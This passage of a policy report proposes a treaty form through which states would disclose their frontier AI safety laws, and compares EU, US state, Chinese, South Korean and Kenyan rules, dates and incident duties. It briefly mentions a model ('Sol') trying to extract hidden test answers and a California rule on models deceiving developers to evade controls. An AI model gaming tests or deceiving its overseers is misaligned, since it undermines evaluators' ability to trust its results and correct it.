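Governments may object that so much detail would help attackers or expose trade secrets. The American review under the June order shows how broadly a government can apply this concern. The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the review's framework, but Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026) reported that it had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

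The objection is much stronger for test results than for the testing arrangements. A report might contain the exact prompts that made a model explain how to build a weapon, or describe a security flaw that the developer hasn't fixed. Test questions also need protection because developers could train their models on them, and models may try to extract hidden answers, as Sol did. None of the nine questions requires disclosing this material. Knowing that a federal agency has 30 days with a model and can't block its release doesn't help anyone misuse the model.

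Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) makes a similar distinction by asking the president to publish the framework itself. Journalists have already reported how long the review lasts, that it is voluntary, and that the government has no veto. The United States could therefore answer several of the questions without revealing anything new.

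Some facts about a testing arrangement need protection. If a statement named the models under review, competitors could guess their release dates, and an intelligence agency may not want to reveal which capabilities it can test. A treaty could let states answer "withheld" to the questions on access and method, but not when the true answer is "none". It shouldn't allow "withheld" for the triggering event, the legal basis or the consequence of a bad result. Developers have to know these to comply, and a government that keeps them from everyone else gives other states no reason to trust its tests.

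## Timelines and update cadence: the record of laws and models over time

Illinois has made outside audits compulsory for frontier developers from 1 January 2028. A national statement that mentioned the audits without the date would make the requirement look as if it were already in force. A single law can have half a dozen dates, which complicates what should be the easiest item to report.

### Five laws and their calendars

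The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 but gave AI companies no new duties that day. Under the schedule in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the act's bans on certain uses of AI applied from 2 February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025. The European Commission's power to fine those models' providers began a year later, on 2 August 2026. According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, three years after the act entered into force.

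Even specialist reporters mix up these dates. Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* announced that the act would come into force on 2 August 2025, a year after it did. The article also gave the correct dates for new models, older models and penalties, but an official filling in a form with only one date field might well have copied the wrong date.

In July 2026 the EU used an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, to postpone the duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. Stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028, a year later than before. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up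 their national authorities.

The Omnibus also added bans on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, starting on 2 December 2026. It did not change the start date for the rules on general-purpose models, and National Law Review warns companies not to treat it as a broad pause. If the EU reported only that it had "delayed the AI Act", a reader interested in frontier models would wrongly conclude that the rules for those models had been delayed.

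California's timeline is much simpler. The governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, written before the signing, explains that the attorney general could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from the day the law took effect.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, three weeks after California's law. The government promised to wait at least a year before imposing fines, so penalties would start later than the statute provides.

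The start date of New York's RAISE Act changed after the governor approved it. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* reports that she approved it on 19 December 2025, on condition that the legislature pass agreed amendments. The original text would have taken effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which works out to 19 March 2026. On 27 March, she signed the amendment that moved the start to 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The original version may have formally been in effect for the eight days in between, though it seems very unlikely that anyone would have enforced it. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* gives the start date as 1 July 2027, which conflicts with the bill itself.

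*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Illinois governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the state disclosure and whistleblower rules take effect on 1 January 2027, and the duties on safety frameworks and audits take effect a year later.

| Rules | Adopted | In force | Safety duties apply | Penalties apply |
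|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 13 June 2024 | 1 August 2024 | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for older models | 2 August 2026 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 21 January 2025 | 22 January 2026 | 22 January 2026 | After a grace period of at least a year |
| California SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 19 December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
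| Illinois SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, or 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits | No earlier than each duty |

In the "in force" column, the EU's date is 17 months earlier than California's, but California could fine a frontier developer seven months before the EU could. New York and Illinois have the same date in that column, although a large developer must publish its safety framework a year earlier in New York.

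### Four dates and a log of changes

A treaty could avoid these mistakes by asking for four dates for each safety duty: when the government adopted the rule, when it entered into force, when developers must comply, and when the regulator can punish those who don't. The dates should be for each duty rather than the whole law, because a single law can have many. The amended AI Act has at least eight start dates and deadlines, the last in 2030, and most have nothing to do with frontier models.

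Each date also needs a definition, especially "adopted". The European Parliament (2026) approved the Omnibus on 16 June, and the Council, which represents the member states, followed on 29 June, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. The two institutions signed it on 8 July and published it on 24 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Any of these four dates could count as the date of adoption. Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier models and artificial intelligence including capacity building* marks SB 53 as "adopted" twice, on 13 and 29 September 2025. The treaty could define adoption as the last approval a rule needs, which is usually a signature.

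The most useful date to report for penalties is the first day the regulator is prepared to impose them. South Korea would therefore report the end of its grace period, and mark that date as a promise if the statute allows fines sooner. A government can withdraw a promise more easily than it can amend a statute, so readers need to know whether the date comes from a promise or the statute.

Current dates don't show how often a government has moved them, so a government that postponed its rules every year would always appear to be about to introduce them. Suppose two states both report that a duty will apply from 2 December 2027. One chose that date at the outset, while the other has already postponed the duty by sixteen months, as the EU did for stand-alone high-risk systems. A developer deciding whether to start preparing would want to know which state had postponed. States could disclose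 this in a log that lists the old date, the new date and the legal text for each change.

The log would still miss changes that a legislature is about to make. The EU published the Omnibus only nine days before the deadline it postponed, so a company that consulted an accurate statement in early July 2026 would have seen a deadline that was postponed within weeks. States could also list pending bills, but most legislatures have many and pass few. The optional note is probably a better place for an amendment that is close to adoption.

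### Intervals already in use

How often a state should renew its statement is a separate matter, and existing rules offer a wide choice of intervals.

| What someone must renew or review | Regular interval | Extra duty when something changes |
|---|---|---|
| A state's climate pledge | Five years | None comparable |
| A large developer's disclosure statement in New York | Two years | Renew after a material change or a transfer of the model's ownership |
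| A large developer's safety framework in California and New York | One year | Publish a material change, with reasons, within 30 days |
| A developer's safety framework under the EU Code | One year | Send updates to the AI Office within five business days |
| Model reports under the EU Code, for a developer's most capable models | Six months | Update when monitoring shows a need |
| Summaries of risk from internal use in New York | Three months, or another agreed schedule | Written updates as appropriate |

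Except for the climate pledges, all of these concern companies. Companies need shorter intervals than governments because they may release several models a year, and each one can undermine the risk assessment for the one before. The New York disclosure statement is nevertheless a good model for a treaty. The statement, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), consists mainly of names, addresses, owners and contacts, which officials can check. The developer must renew it by a fixed deadline or when a named event occurs, whichever comes first. Late filers face a penalty of $1,000 a day, which would be hard to match in a treaty.

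UNFCCC guidance also asks each party to state the circumstances in which it may revise the values behind its pledge. An AI form could follow this example by asking each state for the date of its next scheduled review of the coverage threshold, or "none". Fisher Phillips notes that California must review its definitions of frontier models and developers every year from 2027. New York's new AI office must publish a yearly report from 2028 that includes any recommended changes to the law. Foreign developers could use those dates to anticipate a change in the threshold.

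### How much models change between statements

METR's time horizon for software tasks gives a rough idea of how quickly models improve. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), and Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), both put the doubling time of such horizons at about four months. If that rate continued, the growth over t months would be:

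growth = 2^(t/4)

If the doubling time is four months, six months brings growth by a factor of about 2.8. The table compares this rate with METR's estimate of a seven-month doubling time over the longer period from 2019 to 2025.

| Time between statements | Growth if horizons double every 4 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| One year | 8 times | 3.3 times |
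| Two years | 64 times | 11 times |
| Five years | About 33,000 times | About 380 times |

The last row illustrates only how outdated a statement can become, and should not be read as a forecast. Officials who filed a statement five years ago would have had very different models in mind when they described their testing rules. The larger figure assumes fifteen consecutive doublings at a constant rate, and it is 86 times the smaller one, although the two differ only in doubling time. At that rate, a horizon of 16 hours would grow 33,000-fold to about 524,000 hours, or some 260 years of full-time work, which no existing test could measure. METR already calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

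The calculation also at least partly measures the wrong thing. A state that has kept a threshold of 10^25 FLOP can still truthfully report it however much models have improved, though the answer becomes less informative about danger. The answer would become false only if the law, or the set of developers it covers, changed.

Recent legal history is therefore a better guide to update cadence than the doubling rate. A complete US statement filed on 1 September 2025 would have listed no state law on frontier models. By the following July, three states had signed such laws, and New York had already amended its law. On a five-year cycle, other governments would not have received an updated statement until September 2030.

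### Renewal by date or by event

A fixed deadline is easy to administer because the secretariat knows who is late, but changes can go unreported until the next deadline. If statements were due every 1 January, the Illinois law signed on 6 July 2026 would not appear until 179 days later. Shorter intervals would reduce the delay, but most states would then repeatedly file the same answers.

Event-triggered updates reach readers sooner than scheduled ones, and states don't have to file when nothing has happened. But readers can't tell whether silence means the policy is unchanged or a ministry forgot to report. A vague trigger makes this worse, as the Arms Trade Treaty's eight updates in a decade suggest. SB 53 requires large developers to publish any "material modification" of their frameworks but doesn't define the term (DLA Piper, 2025). A treaty with similar wording would leave each government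 to decide whether its own changes mattered.

It would be safer to name the events:

- The state changes a coverage threshold or its counting rule.
- It adopts, amends or repeals a safety duty, or moves one of the four dates.
- It gives a power over developers to a different body.
- A government testing arrangement begins or ends.
- A developer comes under the rules for the first time.

The last trigger concerns developers because a similar one for models would require updates too often. If more than a hundred models pass 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, as Kumar and Manning forecast, the EU might have to file dozens of nearly identical updates a year. New developers become covered less often, and an update about one gives other governments more information, especially when the developer is the first in its country.

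A trigger based on capabilities, such as a doubling of time horizons, would require states to agree on a test, and the best-known test is least reliable for the models that would matter most. A jump in capabilities also doesn't change what a state has to report unless the state responds to it.

Thirty days seems a reasonable time limit for reporting a law, since California and New York give companies that long to publish and justify a changed framework. The period should run from the law's adoption, not its entry into force. Under that rule, the United States would have had to report the Illinois law by 5 August 2026, almost five months before its first duties took effect. If the period had run from entry into force, the report would have been due on 31 January 2027, when developers should already have been complying.

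Each state could also confirm once a year that its statement is still correct, so that readers wouldn't have to guess what silence means. The secretariat could then republish the whole statement with the new confirmation date. Readers wouldn't have to search earlier filings, as they do when a state declares "Nothing new to declare" on the biological weapons forms. If every state confirmed on the same day, readers would also have all the states' answers for a common date, which event-triggered updates alone can't provide. The end of January would suit, because the laws in California, New York and Illinois all take effect on 1 January.

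An official might sign the confirmation without checking anything, and an old error would then appear under a recent date. Requiring a complete new statement every few years, perhaps whenever the parties revise the form, would give each ministry a reason to review its answers. Five years would be a tolerable interval for these full statements, but far too long as the only deadline.

### Reporting fatigue

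Ministries that already struggle with other treaties' forms will object to another yearly duty. If 100 states that host no frontier developer each needed an afternoon to complete a full statement, yearly filing would take them 500 afternoons over five years. If nothing changed in that time, filing one full statement followed by four yearly confirmations would require only 100 afternoons and 400 signatures.

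The extra work would fall on governments that keep changing their policies. Between late September 2025 and late September 2026, the United States would have filed at least seven updates under the proposed triggers: one each for the three state laws, New York's amendment, CAISI's new testing agreements, the June executive order and the White House accord. The EU might have filed one for the Omnibus, which let the AI Office inspect companies and impose daily penalties over AI systems they built on their own general-purpose models. South Africa would have filed none because it had no final policy to change.

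Seven updates a year is a modest burden for the American government, although federal officials would have to track what state legislatures pass. The updates might be more of a burden for the governments that read them. The secretariat could help by sending readers only the new log entry instead of the whole statement, so that a foreign ministry could see in a few seconds that, for example, Illinois will require audits starting in 2028.

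## A trial of the list on five jurisdictions

Nobody has yet filled in a form like the one the previous sections describe. The sample form below is an original exercise and does not come from any negotiation. It lists the candidate elements on one page, with answers for the European Union, the United States, China, South Korea and Kenya, which hosts no frontier developer. The answers come from public sources, and no government has checked them.

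The closest precedent is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference. The researchers used public documents to judge how ready 24 countries were for the risks of frontier AI. They answered about 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether it has an official channel for reporting AI incidents, and graded it in 22 areas.

In that study, "No" means only that the researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched. The trial instead uses "none" where a source shows that a rule doesn't exist, and "not found" where the search was inconclusive.

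### The specimen form

Each Party shall base its answers on the official instruments in force on 4 December 2026, including state and provincial law. It shall cite and date the text behind each answer, mark any text that is not binding, and write "none" where it has nothing to report. A Party that answers "none" to question 1 may skip questions 2 to 12.

Each Party shall state:

1. What triggers safety duties for frontier models or their developers (training compute, company size, capability, public use, other or none), and at what value.
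2. Whether that value includes the developer's later training, and the training of a distilled model's parent.
3. Whom the duties bind, and the maximum penalty.
4. Which body can, without a developer's consent, demand information, test a model, block its release, withdraw it or impose a fine.
5. Which dangers developers must assess, and who sets the level of risk that requires action.
6. Which events require a test beforehand, and who carries it out.
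7. What must happen after a bad result, and who decides.
8. The dates of adoption, entry into force, application and first possible penalty for each safety duty.
9. The date of the next scheduled review of the trigger in question 1.
10. Which incidents developers must report, to whom and how soon, and whether harm must have occurred first.
11. What the duties exempt, in the words of the law.
12. How many times each body named under question 4 used each power in the past twelve months, and how many developers it supervises.
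13. The main aims of its national AI strategy.
14. The consultations it has held on AI policy in the past two years.

Questions 1 to 9 condense the elements discussed so far and reduce the nine questions about testing to two. Questions 10 to 12 add incident duties, exemptions and enforcement actions to the original six elements. The last two questions seemed likely to produce only paperwork, and the trial was a chance to check whether they would. The list omits update frequency because the treaty would set it for all states.

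### The answers

| Question | European Union | United States | China | South Korea | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Trigger | More than 10^25 FLOP | Federal: none. California: more than 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Public service that could influence opinion | At least 10^26 FLOP, plus other conditions | None |
| 2. Counting | Later training: yes (non-binding guidelines). Parent: no | California: later training, yes. Parent: not found | Not applicable | Cumulative compute. Parent: not found | Skipped |
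| 3. Who is bound, and penalty | Model providers; €15 million or 3% of turnover | California: frontier developers; $1 million per violation | Service providers; penalties in other laws | AI companies; 30 million won | Skipped |
| 4. Powers | AI Office: all except blocking a release in advance | Federal: none. California: attorney general can seek fines | Cyberspace Administration: information, blocking and suspension; fines under other laws | Science ministry: fines, after corrective orders. Other powers: not found | Skipped |
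| 5. Dangers and level | Systemic risks; developer sets the level (voluntary Code) | California: catastrophic risks; developer | Risks in the security assessment; regulator | Risks over the system's life; level not found | Skipped |
| 6. Tests | Release on the EU market; developer (voluntary Code) | Federal: release; agencies (voluntary). California: as the developer's framework provides | Public launch; provider, with official review | Not found | Skipped |
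| 7. Bad result | Hold back, restrict or withdraw; developer (voluntary Code) or AI Office | Federal: nothing required. California: as the developer's framework provides | No launch; regulator | Corrective order; science ministry | Skipped |
| 8. Dates | 13 June 2024; 1 August 2024; 2 August 2025; 2 August 2026 | California: 29 September 2025, then 1 January 2026 for the rest | July 2023, then 15 August 2023 for the rest | 21 January 2025; 22 January 2026 twice; 2027 or later | Skipped |
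| 9. Next review | Not found | California: 2027, then yearly | Not found | Not found | Skipped |
| 10. Incidents | Serious incidents; AI Office; no fixed number of days in the Act; harm usually needed | Federal: none. California: critical safety incidents; emergency services office; 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk; harm usually needed | None specific to AI | None specific to AI | Skipped |
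| 11. Exemptions | AI systems exclusively for military, defence or national security use; research before release | Not found | Services not offered to the public in China | AI solely for defence or national security | Skipped |
| 12. Enforcement | Safety requests sent in August; number not found | Not found | Not found | Not found; grace period on fines | Skipped |
| 13. Strategy | AI Continent Action Plan, 2025 | AI Action Plan, 2025 | New Generation AI Development Plan, 2017 | National Strategy for AI, 2019 | National AI Strategy 2025–2030 |
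| 14. Consultations | Yes, on the compute guidelines | Yes, on the AI Action Plan | Yes, on rules for human-like AI | Yes, on the decree | Yes, on the Senate's AI bill |

The next table assesses each question. The second-reader column is a judgement, because nobody coded the texts twice.

| Question | Did the answers differ? | Would a second reader agree? | Were public sources enough? | What shortening lost |
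|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Trigger | Yes, all five | Yes, if state law counts | Yes | The EU's appeals and South Korea's other conditions |
| 2. Counting | Yes | Doubtful for the EU, whose Act and guidelines differ | Partly | Rules on synthetic data |
| 3. Who is bound, and penalty | Yes | Yes, except for China's penalties | Mostly | The influence of non-binding guidance |
| 4. Powers | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Staff, and willingness to act |
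| 5. Dangers and level | Partly | No: "systemic" and "catastrophic" overlap | Mostly | How each law defines the danger |
| 6. Tests | Yes | Doubtful where a voluntary code fills in a law | Partly | Access, time and outside evaluators |
| 7. Bad result | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | How often anyone has held a model back |
| 8. Dates | Yes | Yes, once the treaty defines adoption | Yes | Extra time for older models |
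| 9. Next review | Barely | Yes | No: "not found" three times | Little |
| 10. Incidents | Yes | Doubtful without the exact text | Yes | Thresholds for harm |
| 11. Exemptions | Yes | Only in the law's own words | Not for the United States | Words such as "solely" |
| 12. Enforcement | Unknown | Not without a fixed list of actions | No | Unknown |
| 13. Strategy | Only in title | Yes for a title, no for a narrative | Yes | Nearly all the content |
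| 14. Consultations | No | No: readers would include different events | Partly | Whether comments changed anything |

The list gave its clearest results on the trigger, the penalty and the dates. Shortening the answers lost the most detail on questions 5 and 6. For example, Kyrychenko and colleagues describe a measure in the EU's Code that gives independent outside evaluators access to models as part of monitoring after release, but the one-word answer "developer" leaves those evaluators out.

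These results probably make the form look better than it is. Much of it comes from the EU, Californian, Chinese and South Korean laws it was tested on, so it was bound to separate them fairly well. India or Brazil would have been a harder test. Kenya's is the only nil return. The trial also produced only one set of entries, compiled partly from translations and summaries, so it can't show how often readers disagree. Those entries were made by outsiders, who have no reason to flatter a government's policy, whereas its own officials may.

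### When the binding rules are state laws

If the form covered only national law, the United States would answer "none" to question 1, skip the next eleven questions and file almost the same statement as Kenya. Letting countries skip those questions saves Kenyan officials work, but here it would leave out a US state law that binds OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The World Internet Conference study says its researchers "may" count state and provincial rules if they note where the rules apply. A treaty would need to make this mandatory, and could require a separate line for each state or provincial law that puts safety duties on frontier developers. The United States would have had one line on 4 December 2026 and would need three from 1 January 2027, when the New York and Illinois laws take effect.

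The federal government may not want to file those lines. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), which also examines American states, notes that such laws generally remain in force unless Congress overrides them, despite an executive order of December 2025. A federal government that opposes a state's law could omit it or describe it unfavorably. Letting the state's agency check the line before filing would reduce that risk, though the federal government would still sign the statement.

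### When a union files for its members

France presents the opposite problem because the EU sets its rules for frontier models. Answering "none" to question 1 would be accurate for French law but would leave out the EU rules that apply in France. If all 27 member states answered 10^25 instead, a reader would count 28 governments with that threshold, including the EU, although only the EU set it. The World Internet Conference study counts EU regulations separately for France, Germany and Italy, which is sensible for showing what applies in each country but would count a single policy three times.

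A better arrangement would have the EU answer the whole form and each member refer to the EU's statement. Members would still need to answer question 11 themselves, since the EU's treaties leave national security to them. This would produce 68 answers, 14 from the EU and two from each member, compared with 392 if all 28 submitted complete statements.

This works only if the EU's member states join the treaty too. If the EU joined alone, as it has so far with the Council of Europe's AI convention, nobody would be responsible for reporting on French or German military models.

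### A draft law and a nil return

Kenya's "none" would have been harder to justify if the form had covered draft laws. The Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest, The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026) records that a senator's AI bill appeared on 19 February and had its first reading on 2 April. According to iAfrica's *Kenya's Senate Debates AI Bill That Would Criminalize Deepfakes*, the bill would have sorted AI into four risk tiers and created a commissioner who could penalise companies and make them change their algorithms. On paper, it would have given Kenya a stronger regulator than Britain's.

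The Senate's technology committee then rejected the bill, as *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (Ngugi, 2026) reported in October. The committee thought the bill's penalties were too harsh and its rules too heavy for a young industry. On 4 December, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that the committee had recommended that the Senate not proceed with the bill.

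Outside trackers describe the bill differently. Mzalendo's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* lists it at the second-reading stage, and Digital Policy Alert lists it as "under deliberation". These labels may be formally correct, because a committee's recommendation doesn't by itself end a bill. But one reader could record Kenya's draft as rejected and another as advancing, though both would agree that no such law is in force.

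Counting drafts can also reward governments for introducing them. Under the World Internet Conference's criteria for laws and policies, a bill before the legislature is enough for the third of five grades. A country with a national strategy and ethical principles but no bill gets only the fourth. Kenya's bill met the condition for the third grade on 31 August, the study's cut-off date, but the committee had rejected it by mid-October.

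A treaty that covered drafts would also have required Kenya to report the bill's publication, its first reading and its rejection. More filings would follow, because the ministry plans to start work on a new bill in January 2027, according to The Standard's *AI budget gap raises election preparedness fears*. Under the specimen form, Kenya would have had nothing to update all year.

Kenya's answer of "None" would leave out its Data Protection Act of 2019, which, as Ngugi notes, covers some automated decisions. The World Internet Conference study excludes general data-protection law unless it explicitly mentions AI. A treaty could do the same, and Kenya could then mention the act in its optional note. The treaty would also need a rule for court orders. iAfrica reports that Kenya's High Court issued an order in February after petitioners complained that safeguards for high-risk AI were missing,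 and an official would have to decide whether it was an "official instrument".

### Which incidents developers must report

Other governments can judge from a state's accident-reporting duties whether it is likely to hear about a dangerous failure. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, compared the duties in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. They also applied their own eight-criterion test for deciding when an incident needs an international response to ten incidents. Five qualified for a full response and two for a lower level of alert, and three were discarded.

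Gomez and colleagues mainly criticize the EU and California laws because most duties begin only after harm. On their reading, neither law would make the theft of a frontier model's weights reportable before the thieves used them. California does make an exception for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. Global health rules, by contrast, require governments to report even a single case of smallpox. A state could write an AI law on that principle, so it is worth asking whether harm must come first, even though the EU and California currently give similar answers.

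Gomez and colleagues write that stolen weights count in California if the theft leads to death, injury or property damage, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) quotes the clause as requiring death or bodily injury. One of them may have used an earlier version of the bill. A theft that caused $10 million in property damage and hurt nobody would meet only the first test, so the form should quote the trigger instead of paraphrasing it.

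Someone who searched the EU's AI Act for "serious incident" could easily enter the wrong deadlines. The same paper lists the deadlines in Article 73, which are two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for other incidents. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that Article 73 concerns high-risk systems, whereas Article 55 makes providers of the riskiest general-purpose models report to the AI Office. Article 55 requires those reports "without undue delay" and gives no number of days.

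Laws that otherwise look the same can have different deadlines. New York's amended RAISE Act adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident but gives developers 72 hours to report one, instead of California's usual 15 days.

The classification paper found no AI-specific reporting mandate outside the EU and California as of May 2026, and the answers for China and South Korea rely on that finding. The World Internet Conference study credits six of its 24 countries with "relatively stable" arrangements for reporting incidents. The two findings are compatible because the study counts EU law for each of its three EU members and looks for official reporting channels as well as legal duties.

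Gomez and colleagues also want regulators to combine small incidents that share a cause. At its peak, the Grok chatbot produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexual images an hour, each of which might look minor compared with a catastrophe. EU rules for banks already require this, but neither frontier law does, and Schwab and colleagues found the same gap across the twenty jurisdictions they studied. Almost every jurisdiction would answer "no" to a question about it this year, so negotiators could leave it for a later revision.

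### What the law leaves out

A yes-or-no question about military exemptions would have misled readers about China. The EU and South Korea would answer "yes". China could answer "no" because its generative AI measures cover services offered to the public, which leaves out military systems without an explicit exemption. A reader might then wrongly conclude that Chinese regulators inspect military models. Asking what the duties exempt or otherwise don't cover avoids this mistake.

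"Military AI is exempt" would also be too short. South Korea's exemption contains the word "solely", so a company that sells the same model to the army and the public is still covered by the law. If the company trains a separate version for the army, that version may be exempt. This is less certain in the EU, where the exemption refers to AI systems but the frontier duties apply to the models inside them. A twenty-word quotation would preserve these differences.

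The American entry remained "not found". Before filing, American officials would have to settle the legal question of whether California's act covers a model that a company builds only for the Pentagon.

Few other sources cover military uses. The World Internet Conference study leaves them out, and Gomez and colleagues' test discarded a case of military targeting because existing laws exclude such incidents. A rival government might still suspect a hostile motive behind the question, but answering it requires only the text of an exemption, not details of what the armed forces are building.

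### Actions that only governments can count

Question 12 produced the row with the most gaps, which is an argument for including it, because outsiders can't fill those gaps themselves. Any researcher can look up California's threshold, but only the European Commission can say how many safety requests it sent in August. Foreign readers can't check such a number, though states could reduce this problem by linking to each decision they have published and giving a total for the rest.

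The answers also need a fixed list of actions. The World Internet Conference's indicators include penalties, bans, investigations and "regulatory meetings", in which officials summon a company. A form with boxes only for fines and orders would miss those meetings. The list could cover information requests, tests, meetings, orders, withdrawals and fines, with a box for other actions.

### Strategies and consultations

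All five governments have a national AI strategy, so having one doesn't distinguish them. Narrative descriptions of the strategies would differ, but mostly on subjects other than frontier safety. Prabhakar and colleagues report that the US plan contains more than 90 actions on innovation, infrastructure, government adoption and international policy, so a summary could run to several pages before it reached frontier safety.

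A narrative can also make a plan look further along than it is. Kenya's ministry told members of parliament that the 2026/27 budget has no dedicated money for AI and that this could undermine its strategy, according to The Standard. An official summary of the strategy's aims might well leave that out. A link to the strategy would take almost no effort to provide and would give interested readers the same information as a summary.

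The list of consultations did no better. Kenya could report that a Senate committee invited comments on the AI bill and that the ministry consulted separately on a national policy. *What Kenya's AI Bill Gets Wrong About Political Expression* (Orembo, 2026) treats that separation as the problem, because the bill may have ignored the ministry's process. Yet listing both consultations would make Kenya look diligent. Consultations matter to citizens, who may want to know whether anyone read their comments, but it is hard to name a foreign ministry or developer that would decide anything differently because of the list.

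### Hours for a small state

Under the skip rule, Kenya would write one word about safety rules and two essays on other subjects. The estimate below shows how many hours that would take in a first filing, based on assumptions rather than measurements.

| Task | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that no frontier rules are in force | One official searches the gazette and the statute database | 3 |
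| Check the answer | One government lawyer | 1 |
| Write "none" and sign | One official | 0.5 |
| Describe the strategy | Two pages at four hours each, and two hours' clearance in each of three ministries | 14 |
| List consultations | Two hours' searching in each of three bodies, and two hours to compile | 8 |
| Total | | 26.5 |

The last two questions account for 22 of the 26.5 hours of work, or 83%. They would still account for 55% if the legal search took twice as long as assumed and the writing half as long. Without them, the work takes 4.5 hours, so dropping them across 100 states like Kenya would cut the total from 2,650 hours to 450.

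The skip rule saves less time. Without it, if an official spent 20 minutes confirming "none" for each of questions 2 to 12, the core of the form would take about eight hours instead of 4.5. That extra half-day would be a real burden for a ministry that must ask the Treasury and development partners for AI money, as Kahawatungu's *Kenya Plans AI Law in 2027 as MPs Raise Concerns Over Misinformation* reports.
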